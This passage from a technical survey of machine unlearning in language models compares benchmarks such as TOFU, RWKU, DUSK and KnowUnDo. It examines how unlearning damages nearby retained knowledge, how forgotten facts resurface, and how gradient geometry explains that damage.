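With the reworded questions, the two sets scored almost the same after unlearning. The similar set lost a larger percentage mainly because it started higher. With the original wording, the similar questions ended 0.02 to 0.08 below those about people in the same profession. Rewording therefore removed most of the difference in final scores, as one would expect if much of the extra damage came from the form of the questions.

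The higher starting score probably comes from how Chang and Lee built the set. To fill the patterns, they asked GPT-4o for "a question that everyone can answer", while for the other sets they asked for questions based on a Wikipedia passage. The similar questions may therefore cover better-known facts. They may also ask for dates more often, and a model can get a date wrong more easily than the name of a river. A better control would use questions about the same facts in both forms.

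In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how forgotten knowledge returns when a model trains on harmless data. They made models forget ten TOFU authors, then trained some of the models on other questions about those authors, such as where they were born, and others on questions asking for the full names of different authors.

The second kind of training brought back more of the forgotten names, although its data did not include them. In one run with gradient ascent, it restored names after a few updates, while training on questions about the forgotten authors restored none, so the names must still have been in the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning had suppressed stock phrases such as "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the names that followed. Answers about retained authors use the same phrases, so suppressing the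 phrases would damage those answers too.

Yoon and colleagues then had GPT-4o rewrite the forget questions in varied forms before unlearning. The average utility score for retained authors rose from 0.16 to 0.31, and their ROUGE score rose from 0.10 to 0.41. Scores for real authors rose less, from 0.40 to 0.49, and those for world facts hardly changed. The gain was largest where the retained questions shared the forget set's patterns. But rewriting also made forgetting faster, so the model needed fewer harmful updates. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of question form.

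A neighbor score can fall without any change to the model's weights. When Jin and colleagues prompted Llama 3 to behave as if it had forgotten a person, its score on questions about that person's neighbors fell from 85.3 to 46.5. The model had lost no knowledge, but a user would still have got worse answers. The large losses that Chang and Lee found under refusal fine-tuning and DPO may also consist partly of refusals that spread to other questions.

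### Unlearning from running text

Chang and Lee's forget data consisted entirely of questions and answers. A publisher or private person would more likely supply articles or web pages, which rarely repeat one question pattern dozens of times. RWKU allows a rough comparison because Jin and colleagues tested neighbor knowledge with both questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia. The table shows ROUGE scores for Llama 3.

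| Method and training text | Neighbors: blanks | Neighbors: questions | Forgotten person: blanks | Forgotten person: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 95.6 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 76.4 |
| Refusal fine-tuning on questions | 86.9 | 45.6 | 72.7 | 13.4 |
| Gradient ascent on the model's own text | 84.6 | 73.6 | 39.1 | 31.6 |
| Gradient ascent on Wikipedia text | 68.6 | 68.6 | 40.7 | 36.5 |

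Refusal fine-tuning lowered the model's score on questions about neighbors by 47 percent, but its score on fill-in-the-blank sentences about them fell by only 9 percent. Much of the knowledge was still available when the model completed sentences. The model also still filled in most of the blanks about the forgotten person, so the method mainly changed how it responds to questions.

Gradient ascent on text the model had written itself caused similar losses in both formats, 14 percent on questions and 12 percent on blanks. Training on Wikipedia text caused a larger loss on blanks (28 percent) than on questions (20 percent). The blanks come from Wikipedia sentences, so the larger loss was again on the format closer to the training text. With gradient ascent, Phi-3, a smaller model, also lost more on questions after training on its own text and more on blanks after training on Wikipedia.

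These results suggest that Chang and Lee's finding applies more broadly, and that damage is greatest on tests that resemble the forget text in form, whatever that form is. They do not establish this, because the texts also differ in content. Wikipedia passages about a person contain much other information, as Jin and colleagues note. A page about King names actors, directors and other writers, and gradient ascent makes those names less likely along with the facts about King. That could explain why Wikipedia text did more damage to neighbors overall while removing about as much knowledge of the target.

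Running text also contains many ordinary words that nobody wants the model to forget. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) applied unlearning only to selected tokens. In tests with two benchmarks and six existing methods, this preserved significantly more utility on the retain set. In *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026) used the model's uncertainty at each position to separate words that carry information from words that provide sentence structure. Giving more weight to the uncertain positions improved both forgetting and utility compared with earlier methods of this kind. Both results fit the idea that part of the collateral damage comes from making the model less likely to produce the common language around a fact.

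A direct test would remove the same facts from two copies of a model, using question-answer pairs for one and paragraphs for the other, and then ask both copies the same neighbor questions. If performance still dropped most on similar questions in the copy trained on paragraphs, shared question patterns in the forget set could not be the cause.

### Which neighbors protect the others

Chang and Lee next used each neighbor set in turn for the retain loss and tested the model on all three. They ran every combination with the ordinary retain loss and with the KL version. The table shows their utility scores averaged over the four unlearning methods.

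| Retain loss and training set | Tested on linked people | Tested on same profession | Tested on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| No retain loss | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary, linked people | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary, same profession | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary, similar questions | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| KL, linked people | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
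| KL, same profession | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| KL, similar questions | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Training on similar questions gave the best result on all three tests with the KL loss, but only on the similar-questions test with the ordinary loss. With the ordinary loss, training on linked people protected knowledge about linked people slightly better, and the two training sets did equally well at protecting knowledge about people in the same profession.

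The score of 0.41 may overstate the benefit. Chang and Lee list only one set of questions of each kind and use the sets for both training and testing, so the model may have trained on the questions in its test. That can't fully explain the score, though, because training on people in the same profession barely helped with questions about those people. A retain set that repeats a few patterns may mainly teach the model to keep answering questions that follow those patterns.

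The other two tests avoid this problem and show a smaller benefit. Compared with no retain loss, training on similar questions raised the average score by about 0.03 for linked people and by 0.03 to 0.05 for people in the same profession. All the scores remained far below their starting values. Results also varied widely between methods. NPO with the ordinary loss scored 0.37 on similar questions after training on them, no better than with no retain loss.

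"Protects best" therefore fairly describes most of the averages, but the protection is weak. One reason may be that Chang and Lee required every run to reach a similar level of forgetting. A retain loss usually slows forgetting, so a run with one may have needed stronger or longer training to reach that level, which would offset some of the benefit.

Choosing retain data close to the target made only a small difference in another test. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) builds its own neighbor set for each person. Replacing this set with general Wikipedia text in the retain loss lowered the average neighbor score from 0.584 to 0.564 with the ordinary loss, and from 0.616 to 0.603 with the KL loss. The forgetting scores changed by less than 0.01.

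### Several neighbor sets and the pairing of examples

Bushipaka and colleagues tested whether one kind of neighbor is enough in a retain set. They used 20 little-known people from an existing dataset, with 98 questions to forget. The retain set for training had 364 questions about directly linked subjects, 1,144 about people in the same profession and 293 about general knowledge. A separate test set of 738 questions covered all three kinds. Before unlearning, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all the questions, including the test set. The model had therefore learned the tested answers recently, as in TOFU, even though the people were real.

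With gradient difference and NPO, the model forgot more when the retain set contained linked subjects than when it contained people in the same profession. With DPO, it forgot less with linked subjects. All three methods kept more utility with people in the same profession. The gap in utility was largest under gradient difference, where training on linked subjects left utility below 0.20 for ten of the 20 targets. With people in the same profession, the forgetting score was above 0.85 for every target and utility reached 0.65, compared with 0.73 before unlearning.

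Bushipaka and colleagues recommend using several kinds of neighbor, but their results give this limited support. A balanced set, with equal numbers from both groups, did no better overall than the single sets, although under NPO and DPO it kept the most utility when they examined the targets one by one. Including general knowledge, the linked-subject set had 657 questions and the same-profession set had 1,437. The larger set's advantage in utility may come from its size rather than its kind of neighbor.

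They also compared four ways of combining the 98 forget questions with the full pool of 1,801 retain questions:

- Fixed one-to-one pairing uses the same 98 retain questions in every pass through the data.
- Random one-to-one pairing draws 98 new ones for each pass.
- Cyclic pairing goes through all 1,801 and repeats the forget questions as often as necessary.
- Modular Entity-Level Unlearning (MELU) also uses all 1,801, but pairs each question about a person with retain questions chosen for that person. It assigns the general questions at random.

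After four passes, both one-to-one versions preserved utility but produced little forgetting. For two difficult targets, the writers Ann Brashares and Ted Kooser, the forgetting score stayed below 0.10, while cyclic pairing and MELU raised it above 0.50. Bushipaka and colleagues conclude that one-to-one pairing is inefficient and gives poor results.

However, the methods received very different amounts of training. Four passes involve 392 pairs with one-to-one pairing and 7,204, about 18 times as many, with cyclic pairing or MELU. Bushipaka and colleagues also ran random one-to-one pairing with DPO for 100 passes, or 9,800 pairs. That run reached a forgetting score of 0.79 and a utility of 0.78, above the target model's utility. Judging from that run, the poor results of one-to-one pairing after four passes seem to come more from too little training than from the pairing itself.

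Cyclic pairing and MELU use the same questions and the same number of pairs, so the difference in their results is easier to interpret. MELU improved forgetting by 12 percent under DPO while maintaining utility, and slightly under NPO. Bushipaka and colleagues suggest that pairing a forget question with an unrelated retain question makes the updates less consistent. In their example, MELU would pair a question about Varchi with one about Florence, where he was born, instead of one about another target's hometown.

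These experiments do not test Chang and Lee's finding about question form. The linked and general questions were already fixed in the original dataset, so Bushipaka and colleagues could not build a separate set of similar questions. Instead, they wrote the new questions in a common style and found that their similarity to the forget questions averaged 40 percent. Chang and Lee would class questions with a score that low as dissimilar, but the scores may not be comparable because Chang and Lee mask names before measuring similarity.

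MELU also requires a clear division between what the model should forget about a person and what it should keep about the people and places around them. Bushipaka and colleagues acknowledge that this division may not exist when several people share attributes or contexts.

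## Tests where the same text or question holds what to forget and what to keep

In the tests described so far, each question is about either something to forget or something to keep, though real questions often involve both. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* that this separation makes the task too easy. A method can score well by recognizing questions about what to forget and refusing to answer them, without separating the two kinds of knowledge inside the model.

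Their clearest demonstration uses a filter and leaves the model unchanged. The filter searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of an author to be forgotten and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. On the request to forget twenty authors, it blocked 99.7 percent of the forget questions and none of the retain questions. It missed only one question-answer pair, which gave just the author's last name. The filter works because TOFU's authors are separate and nearly every pair contains an author's full name.

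ECO trains a classifier to spot forget questions and scrambles them before they reach the model. On WMDP, the standard test software introduces each question with its subject, and the names of many retain subjects contain the word "college". Thaker and colleagues found that the first published version of ECO relied on that word. Without the introductory line, the classifier was right only 37 percent of the time, worse than chance.

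They also surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024, drawn from a public list that they acknowledge may be biased. Separate forget and retain questions were used in 82 percent of the papers. Almost half used at least one of five popular benchmarks, and TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31 percent. The papers using the five benchmarks received more than 80 percent of all citations to papers on the list. A flaw in a few tests could therefore affect much of what researchers believed about unlearning at the time.

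### Two questions in one prompt

Thaker and colleagues joined pairs of TOFU questions, one from the forget set and one from the retain set. One prompt asks for the name of an author born in Astana in 1952 and then for the name of an author born in Accra in 1953. The first, Nikolai Abilov, is in the forget set, and the second, Adwoa Ampomah, is in the retain set. The retrained model made up an answer about the first author and named the second correctly, so a model can fail the forget question and still answer the retain question in the same prompt.

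An unlearned model trained with DPO to prefer refusals declined to answer either question, while ECO answered both correctly and so revealed the forgotten name. Across the full set of pairs, DPO and ECO scored much lower on retain questions than when they received the same questions alone. Gradient ascent scored about the same either way, but its score on the questions alone was already lower than theirs.

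BLUR, a benchmark by Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), extends the idea to four existing tests. For a Harry Potter test, one prompt combines a question about what Harry sees in the Mirror of Erised with a question about the name of Iorek Byrnison's kingdom, which comes from a different series of novels. BLUR also tests whether further training on harmless text brings forgotten knowledge back.

Hu and colleagues scored the unlearned model by how much of the original model's answer to the retain question it reproduced:

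$$\text{score}=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(a_{\text{original}},a_{\text{unlearned}})}{|a_{\text{original}}|}$$

LCS is the length of the longest shared sequence of words, as in MUSE's utility score. The table shows the score for the retain question alone, then the score when a forget question came first. Li and colleagues adapted the SCRUB method from image classification.

| Method | Harry Potter | WMDP | RWKU | TOFU |
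|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 → 0.14 | 0.23 → 0.06 | 0.25 → 0.09 | 0.32 → 0.31 |
| with KL retain loss | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.29 → 0.08 | 0.26 → 0.09 | 0.59 → 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.30 → 0.15 | 0.19 → 0.06 | 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.52 → 0.30 |
| with KL retain loss | 0.30 → 0.14 | 0.20 → 0.03 | 0.21 → 0.06 | 0.57 → 0.36 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.10 | 0.33 → 0.11 | 0.48 → 0.28 |

Scores fell by at least half on the Harry Potter test and by 63 to 84 percent on WMDP and RWKU. On TOFU, the score for gradient ascent again hardly changed.

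These falls probably overstate the damage. Hu and colleagues do not report how the original models scored on the combined prompts, and an example in their paper suggests that those models would also have lost points. When asked only about Euler's theorem, the original Zephyr-7B, before any unlearning, gave a statement about powers of an integer and a prime number. When a question about norovirus came first, it began a different statement about products of prime factors, which would have scored poorly against the first answer.

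In a harder version, each question combines what to forget and what to keep. Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions comparing Harry Potter with *The Lord of the Rings*, such as how the Elder Wand and the One Ring reflect the corrupting influence of power. Another language model rated each answer from 1 to 5 on two measures, avoiding Harry Potter and giving correct information about *The Lord of the Rings*. One model repeated the question and scored 5 for avoidance and 1 for retained information. Most answers got the top mark for avoidance, but more than 80 percent scored below 3 for retained information.

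Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a good answer to such a question would be. The original model was also a weak standard, because its answer about the wand and the ring included the claim that the One Ring is not a physical object.

A question can also mention forget material without being about it. Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", much as *RA²* did with a wider range of terms. This lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B unlearned with RMU by 28 points, to about the level of guessing, but generally raised the original model's accuracy. When Hu and colleagues inserted terms from a longer list, accuracy fell from 61.0 to 49.7 percent with RMU but changed by less than two points with gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. The vulnerability therefore seems to come from RMU rather than from unlearning in general.

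### Lost knowledge, refusal or surviving knowledge

When a prompt combines a forget question with a retain question, a model may score low on the retain question because it has lost the fact, refused the whole prompt or become confused by two questions. *SEPS* helps tell these causes apart by scoring the answers to both questions, reversing their order and testing prompts with two retain questions or two forget questions.

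Its main measure is

$$\text{separability}=\max(\bar r-\bar f,\,0)$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score on the retain question and $\bar f$ the average score on the forget question, each taken over both orders. A perfect model would score 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that answers everything, so the two averages are more informative than their difference.

On TOFU's two-author request, methods that make the true answer less likely scored 0.02 to 0.04, although one of them had a utility of 0.72 when it received questions one at a time. When the prompt included a forget question, scores on the retain question dropped to about the level the models reached on forget questions alone. The models could still answer the retain questions separately, so the facts had not been removed.

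Methods that train the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.16 to 0.28 and failed differently. The models tended to answer the first question and refuse the second, whatever the questions were about. They looked nearly perfect when the retain question came first, but when the forget question came first, they revealed the fact they were meant to forget and refused the retain question. They also often refused the second question when both were retain questions. Part of the failure therefore comes from training on one question at a time.

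The supposedly forgotten facts reappear, which shows that these models had learned when to refuse but still held the knowledge. Xu and colleagues point out that refusal alone does not establish removal. A test with one question per prompt can fail to distinguish the two.

*SEPS* then trained models on prompts containing both kinds of question, in both orders. Separability rose to 0.55 for the version that teaches refusals and 0.18 for the version that makes the model's predictions on forget material random. Both versions also performed better than the others on prompts with as many as eight questions. Some of the gain may come from practice, because methods tested on TOFU can train on the same retained authors that appear in the test questions. The gain still suggests that much of the problem came from the training format, which is easier to fix than lost knowledge.

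### Documents that share facts

If a model refuses a combined prompt, the user can ask the two questions separately. Splitting the prompt does not help when the same fact appears in both a document to be forgotten and one to be kept. Jiang and colleagues found many such shared facts in MUSE, which does not score them separately. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the *DUSK* benchmark, which gives shared facts their own score.

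One benchmark has 120 invented professors, with 20 facts about each, and five documents about them, each written in a different style, such as an interview or a timeline. All five documents cover the same 60 professors, and each also covers 12 who appear nowhere else. A model that must forget one document should lose its wording and the facts about the 12 professors found only there, but keep the facts about the 60 shared professors and the 48 found only in the other four.

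Five of the seven measures cover the wording of the forgotten document, facts found only in it, shared facts, facts found only in the retained documents, and general ability. The other two are statistical comparisons with a retrained model. The table shows four of the seven measures for six of the nine methods tested on Llama-3-8B. The first three columns are ROUGE scores, and the last is the average of six general tests, including MMLU.

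| Model | Facts only in the forgotten document | Shared facts | Facts only in retained documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Retrained model | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| with ordinary retain loss | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
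| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| Task arithmetic (TAU) | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

The retrained model kept the shared facts almost perfectly because it could learn them from the other four documents. Every unlearning method lowered the score on shared facts by at least a quarter and still left more knowledge of the 12 professors than the retrained model had. The loss of shared facts barely showed in scores on general tests.

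The makeup of the forgotten document helps explain the losses. The document covers 72 professors, and the model should remember 60 of them. A method that makes the whole document less likely also affects those 60.

The methods still differ in how selective they are. If the retrained model's score of 5.2 represents no knowledge, gradient ascent removed 76 percent of what the target model knew about the 12 professors and 51 percent of what it knew about the shared ones. NPO removed 52 and 27 percent, respectively. TAU, which combines gradient ascent on the most strongly memorized passages with a task vector, removed about 70 percent of both.

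Jeung and colleagues conclude that unlearning damages shared facts more than facts found only in the retained documents. That holds for most methods if damage means the drop from the retrained model's score. But the target model was trained on the shared facts in five documents and started about ten points higher on them than on the retained-only facts. After unlearning, the model still scored higher on the shared facts with four of the nine methods and scored lower on them with the other five.

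The size of the damage also depends on when training stopped. Jeung and colleagues ended each run at the first epoch in which the score on facts found only in the retained documents fell below 70. Every method therefore finished below 70 on that measure, though it might have scored higher with less training. Some scored just under 70 and others nearly 20 points lower, so the final scores do not compare the methods at equal utility.

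DUSK is also simpler than real overlap between documents. Each shared fact appears in all four retained documents, while in practice a shared fact might appear in only one. Since DUSK divides its facts by person, a filter for 12 names could block every fact the model must forget, though it would not stop the model from repeating the forget document's wording about the other 60 people.

### What must go and what must stay about one person

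*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) introduces KnowUnDo, a benchmark that splits what to forget from what to keep within a single person or book, so a model can't decide what to forget from the person or book alone. After learning about 60 invented authors, the model must forget their parents, email addresses and home addresses but keep their names, genres, births and awards. For 30 real books, it must stop rewriting or continuing the text but still be able to review the book, recommend it and give basic information about it.

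| Case | Subjects | Forget questions | Retain questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 60 authors | 510 | 549 |
| Copyright | 30 books | 477 | 1,113 |

Tian and colleagues base these divisions on American copyright law and on Californian and European privacy law. The divisions make a workable test but not a settled legal boundary, because whether a use of a book is fair depends on the circumstances, and a birthplace may be harmless for one person and sensitive for another. Unlike the privacy part, the copyright part largely tests what a model will do with its knowledge, since reviewing a novel requires knowing much of the same plot as continuing it.

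The benchmark's two main scores are unlearn success, the percentage of forget questions for which the model's prediction no longer matches the original answer, and retention success, the percentage of retain questions for which it still matches. Averaging them can mislead, because an untouched model and a model that outputs only gibberish both average about 50.

The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The MMLU column comes from the privacy test.

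| Method | Privacy: forgotten | Privacy: retained | Books: forgotten | Books: retained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 45.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 96.6 | 2.5 | 99.6 | 2.8 | 33.1 |
| with retain loss on unrelated data | 97.7 | 2.4 | 99.8 | 0.7 | 42.0 |
| with retain loss on the same people or books | 90.4 | 66.0 | 99.9 | 63.6 | 44.0 |
| MemFlex | 83.0 | 81.8 | 100.0 | 80.2 | 44.4 |

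With unrelated retain data, the model kept most of its MMLU score but lost almost everything it should have remembered about the authors and books. Retain data about the same authors raised retention from 2.4 to 66.0 percent, a far larger gain than close neighbors gave in the tests on real people. The paper describes only one retain set for both training and testing, so the model may have been trained on the tested answers. The benefit also depended on the method. With a KL retain loss on the same data, retention was 64.1 percent for books but only 2.3 percent for privacy.

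MemFlex, the method Tian and colleagues propose, compares how the forget and retain questions would change each part of the model. It then trains only the parts where the two changes point in different directions and the forget questions would cause a large change. MemFlex preserved more of the retained facts in both cases but forgot less of the private information.

When Tian and colleagues put a standard line about being a helpful assistant before each privacy question, the model trained with gradient difference often gave nonsensical answers, while MemFlex changed less. The 66 percent result therefore depended partly on the familiar prompt. A separate classifier trained to sort the questions also did worse, recognizing 84 percent of forget questions without the extra line but only 51 percent with it.

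### When a retained fact gives the forgotten one away

Keeping facts close to the target can also defeat the purpose of unlearning. In *UIPE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a patient, John, whose diabetes diagnosis a model must forget. If the model retains the facts that John needs regular insulin and that insulin is a standard treatment for diabetes, it can infer the diagnosis. A retain loss that protects John's prescription makes this failure, called under-forgetting, more likely.

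One experiment used 12 invented people, with ten pairs of facts about each. Each pair had one fact to forget and another that hints at it. The experiment then applied gradient ascent to three versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Version | Learned | Unlearned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Targets and hints | Targets |
| 2 | Targets | Targets |
| 3 | Targets and hints | Targets and hints |

Version 1 forgot the targets less completely than the other two. The *UIPE* paper concludes that the model had reconstructed them from the hints.

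That is possible, but the experiment does not show it. Version 1 learned twice as many facts about each person as version 2, which could have strengthened its memory of the targets. Version 3 received unlearning updates on twice as many facts. The hints also varied in quality. In one published example, John has type A positive blood, but the hint wrongly includes people with type O among those who can receive it. Training a model only on the hints would be a better test, because it could then answer questions about the targets correctly only by inferring or guessing.

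Such a model is also the retrained model for this task. If the hospital keeps John's prescription in the retain set, a retrained model can infer his diagnosis from it without having seen the diagnosis. An unlearned model that does the same meets the usual standard of matching the retrained model without making John's diagnosis any safer.

*Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter goal. Let $K$ be the facts the model knew, $U$ the facts that unlearning removed and $R$ a set of rules for drawing conclusions. Deep unlearning of a fact $k$ requires

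$$k\notin \mathrm{Ded}_R(K\setminus U)$$

where $\mathrm{Ded}_R$ stands for everything that follows from the remaining facts under those rules, including the facts themselves. Removing everything would satisfy this condition, so the paper also asks the model to keep as many other facts as possible.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making a model forget a fact that it could infer from other facts. For example, the model could infer that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings from their having the same parents. The method searches the model for chains of facts that support the target, then removes a set of facts that breaks every chain. It chooses the set with the lowest total when the model's confidence in each fact is added up.

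Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9 that Arthur is Ron's father, 0.7 that he is Ginny's, 0.8 that Molly is Ron's mother and 0.6 that she is Ginny's. Removing all four facts would remove a total confidence of 3.0. Removing only the two about Ginny breaks both chains and removes 1.3, but the model can then no longer identify her parents. Confidence is also a rough guide to what is worth keeping, since a model can have low confidence in a fact that its users need.

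*Making LLMs Truly Forget* found that removing only the target left it easy to infer, and that removing selected supporting facts harmed utility less than removing all of them. But the result depends on how many chains of supporting facts the search finds, because any chain it misses stays intact.

For John, breaking the chain means removing the prescription, because the model should still know what insulin treats. That removal could register as collateral damage on a neighbor set. Thaker and colleagues raise this problem for RWKU, where a method should score low on the forgotten person and high on the neighbors, and they note that none of its baseline methods achieved both. If a neighbor question reveals a forgotten fact, it may be impossible for any method to do both.

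## How damage to retained knowledge changes with distance

Neighbor sets, like TOFU's ordering of its retained groups, rest on the assumption that unlearning does more harm to retained knowledge that is closer to the forget set. A short calculation shows why this is reasonable, and why retain data that protect a neighbor can also restore the knowledge being unlearned.

### One step of gradient ascent

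Let $f$ be an example to forget and $r$ an example to keep. The gradient $g_f$ lists how fast the loss on $f$ rises as each weight increases, and $g_r$ does the same for $r$. Gradient ascent moves the weights a short way along $g_f$, with the learning rate $\eta$ setting how far:

$$w'=w+\eta\,g_f$$

For a small enough step, the loss on $r$ changes by its slope in each weight times the movement of that weight, added up over all weights. That sum is the inner product of the two gradients:

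$$\ell(r,w')-\ell(r,w)\approx\eta\,g_f\cdot g_r=\eta\,\lVert g_f\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert\cos\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. If both gradients have length 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the loss on $f$ rises by 0.1. The loss on $r$ rises by 0.06 if the cosine is 0.6 and by 0.005 if it is 0.05. If the cosine is negative, forgetting $f$ would make the model slightly better at $r$.

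An ordinary retain loss trains on $r$, which moves the weights by $-\eta\,g_r$. The effect on the forget example is

$$\ell(f,w')-\ell(f,w)\approx-\eta\,g_r\cdot g_f$$

This is the same product with the opposite sign. A training step on the close example lowers the forget loss by 0.06, while a step on the distant one lowers it by 0.005. The table shows the changes in loss when both steps happen together. In its last row, the forget step leaves out the part of $g_f$ that points along $g_r$, as in methods like OrthoGrad.

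| Update | Cosine 0.6: $f$ | Cosine 0.6: $r$ | Cosine 0.05: $f$ | Cosine 0.05: $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget step alone | +0.100 | +0.060 | +0.100 | +0.005 |
| Forget step and retain step | +0.040 | −0.040 | +0.095 | −0.095 |
| Forget step without the part along $g_r$ | +0.064 | 0 | +0.100 | 0 |

With the close example, the retain step cancels 60 percent of the forgetting. This is consistent with the relearning that led Li and colleagues to choose WikiText as the retain set for WMDP. But the close example is the one that needs protection, because the model would have lost almost none of the distant one even without the retain step.

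Leaving out part of the forget step is harmless when there is one example to protect, but when there are thousands, little of $g_f$ may remain. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) turns this problem into a test of whether any single small update to the weights can achieve the required forgetting without raising the retain loss, to first order. Past a certain level of difficulty, no such update exists, and a stricter forgetting requirement makes one harder to find. A developer can run the test before unlearning begins.

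The approximation has several limits. Unlearning takes many steps, and both gradients change along the way. If the model already knows $r$ very well, $g_r$ is close to zero and the first-order term nearly vanishes. The change in loss then depends mainly on the next term, $\tfrac12\eta^2\,g_f^{\top}H_r\,g_f$, where $H_r$ describes how sharply the loss on $r$ curves. Near a minimum that term cannot be negative, so it can only add damage, whatever the sign of the cosine. Common training algorithms such as Adam also rescale each weight's update, so the model doesn't move exactly along $g_f$. Finally, the model may still answer correctly after the loss rises, because the right answer may still be the most likely one.

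### Measures of distance and where they disagree

Calculating gradients for every retained example is expensive, so researchers mostly use substitutes.

| Measure | Two examples are close when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | Training on either would change the weights in similar ways | Expensive, and changes during unlearning |
| Internal representations | The model's activations for them are similar | Depends on the layer and the formula |
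| Text embeddings | A separate language model places them near each other | Ignores how the model being unlearned stores them |
| Links in a knowledge graph | A few recorded facts connect them | Ignores wording |
| Human judgment of topic | People would file them under the same subject | Coarse, and ignores wording |

The choice of distance measure could change which questions count as neighbors. In the shipyard example, Ingrid Dahl's manager Per Moen is one link away from her in a graph, while Chopin may be many links away. But the questions about Dahl's and Chopin's birthdays differ only in the name, so a measure based on text or activations could place the Chopin question closer to the Dahl question than a question about Moen's workshop. *RippleBench* (2025), a tool for building tests at graded distances from any topic, lets the user choose search rank, cosine similarity or path length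 as the measure.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) shows that distance measured only from texts cannot fully predict damage to retained knowledge. It used six small language models trained on English Wikipedia with a procedure that separated biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each. Three unlearning methods then removed biology from all six. At the same level of forgetting, the greatest separation reduced damage to retained knowledge to about a quarter under two of the methods and about three quarters under the third. The forget and retain texts were the same for all six models, so text embeddings and human judges would have given them the same distances.

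*GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) can be used to compare graph distance with internal distance. It takes facts from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. If the model must forget that Einstein won the Nobel Prize, it might have to keep where Einstein was born. The retained fact must use a different kind of relation from the forgotten one, and the two objects, here the Nobel Prize and Einstein's birthplace, must be more than three links apart. Both objects are linked directly to Einstein, so a path of two links always exists, and the rule can only work if the search ignores paths through the subject. GONE's "distant" facts are therefore about the same subject as the forgotten fact, which would count as very close in most other benchmarks.

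Dahal and colleagues then measured how similar the model's representations of the retain and forget questions were. The average cosine similarity was 0.55, with 31 percent of pairs below 0.5 and under 2 percent above 0.8. They conclude that separation in the graph carries over to the model's representations. But they give no figure for questions that are close in the graph, so it is hard to tell whether 0.55 is low.

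Internal similarity did seem to affect damage. After unlearning, the quarter of retain questions least similar to the forget questions had an average answer probability of 0.85, and the most similar quarter had 0.75. Part of this gap may have existed before unlearning, since there are no matching figures from then. The same method averaged 0.852 over all retain questions. If all three figures come from the same run, the middle half must have averaged about 0.90, higher than the least similar quarter, so damage did not rise steadily with similarity.

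### Damage that retraining would also cause

Some loss near the target is what honest removal would produce. If Dahl's record was the yard's only description of a certain welding technique, a model retrained without it would do worse on questions about welding. The total loss on a retained question therefore has two parts:

$$\text{target}-\text{unlearned}=(\text{target}-\text{retrained})+(\text{retrained}-\text{unlearned})$$

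The terms are the three models' scores. Only the second bracket is a fault of the unlearning method.

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, measured that second part for image classifiers, which need little enough compute that retraining them is practical. They trained a model on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, then deleted half or 90 percent of the training pictures of couches. The table shows the percentage of pictures each model classified correctly, averaged over five runs. "Kept" couches are training pictures that stayed in the retain set, and "new" couches are test pictures. Influence unlearning estimates how the deletion would have shifted the weights and applies that shift. Local teacher distillation is Dolgova and Stich's own method.

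| Model | Half deleted: all kept pictures | Half deleted: kept couches | Half deleted: new couches | 90% deleted: kept couches | 90% deleted: new couches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 98.8 | 17.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 32.4 | 16.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 32.0 | 17.6 | 10.8 |
| Random labels | 94.6 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 68.0 | 26.0 |
| Local teacher distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 9.4 |

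With 90 percent of the couches deleted, the model recognized 16 percent of new couches after gradient ascent. The retrained model recognized only 17.8 percent because it had seen so few couches, so the low score after gradient ascent is not a sign of severe damage. On the couches that stayed in the training data, the retrained model scored 98.8 percent and the gradient ascent model 32.4, so nearly all of that loss was unnecessary. After random-label unlearning, which trains the model to give deleted pictures arbitrary labels, the model recognized more new couches than the retrained model did. This probably means that some of what it learned from the deleted pictures survived, which would look like good retention without the retrained model for comparison.

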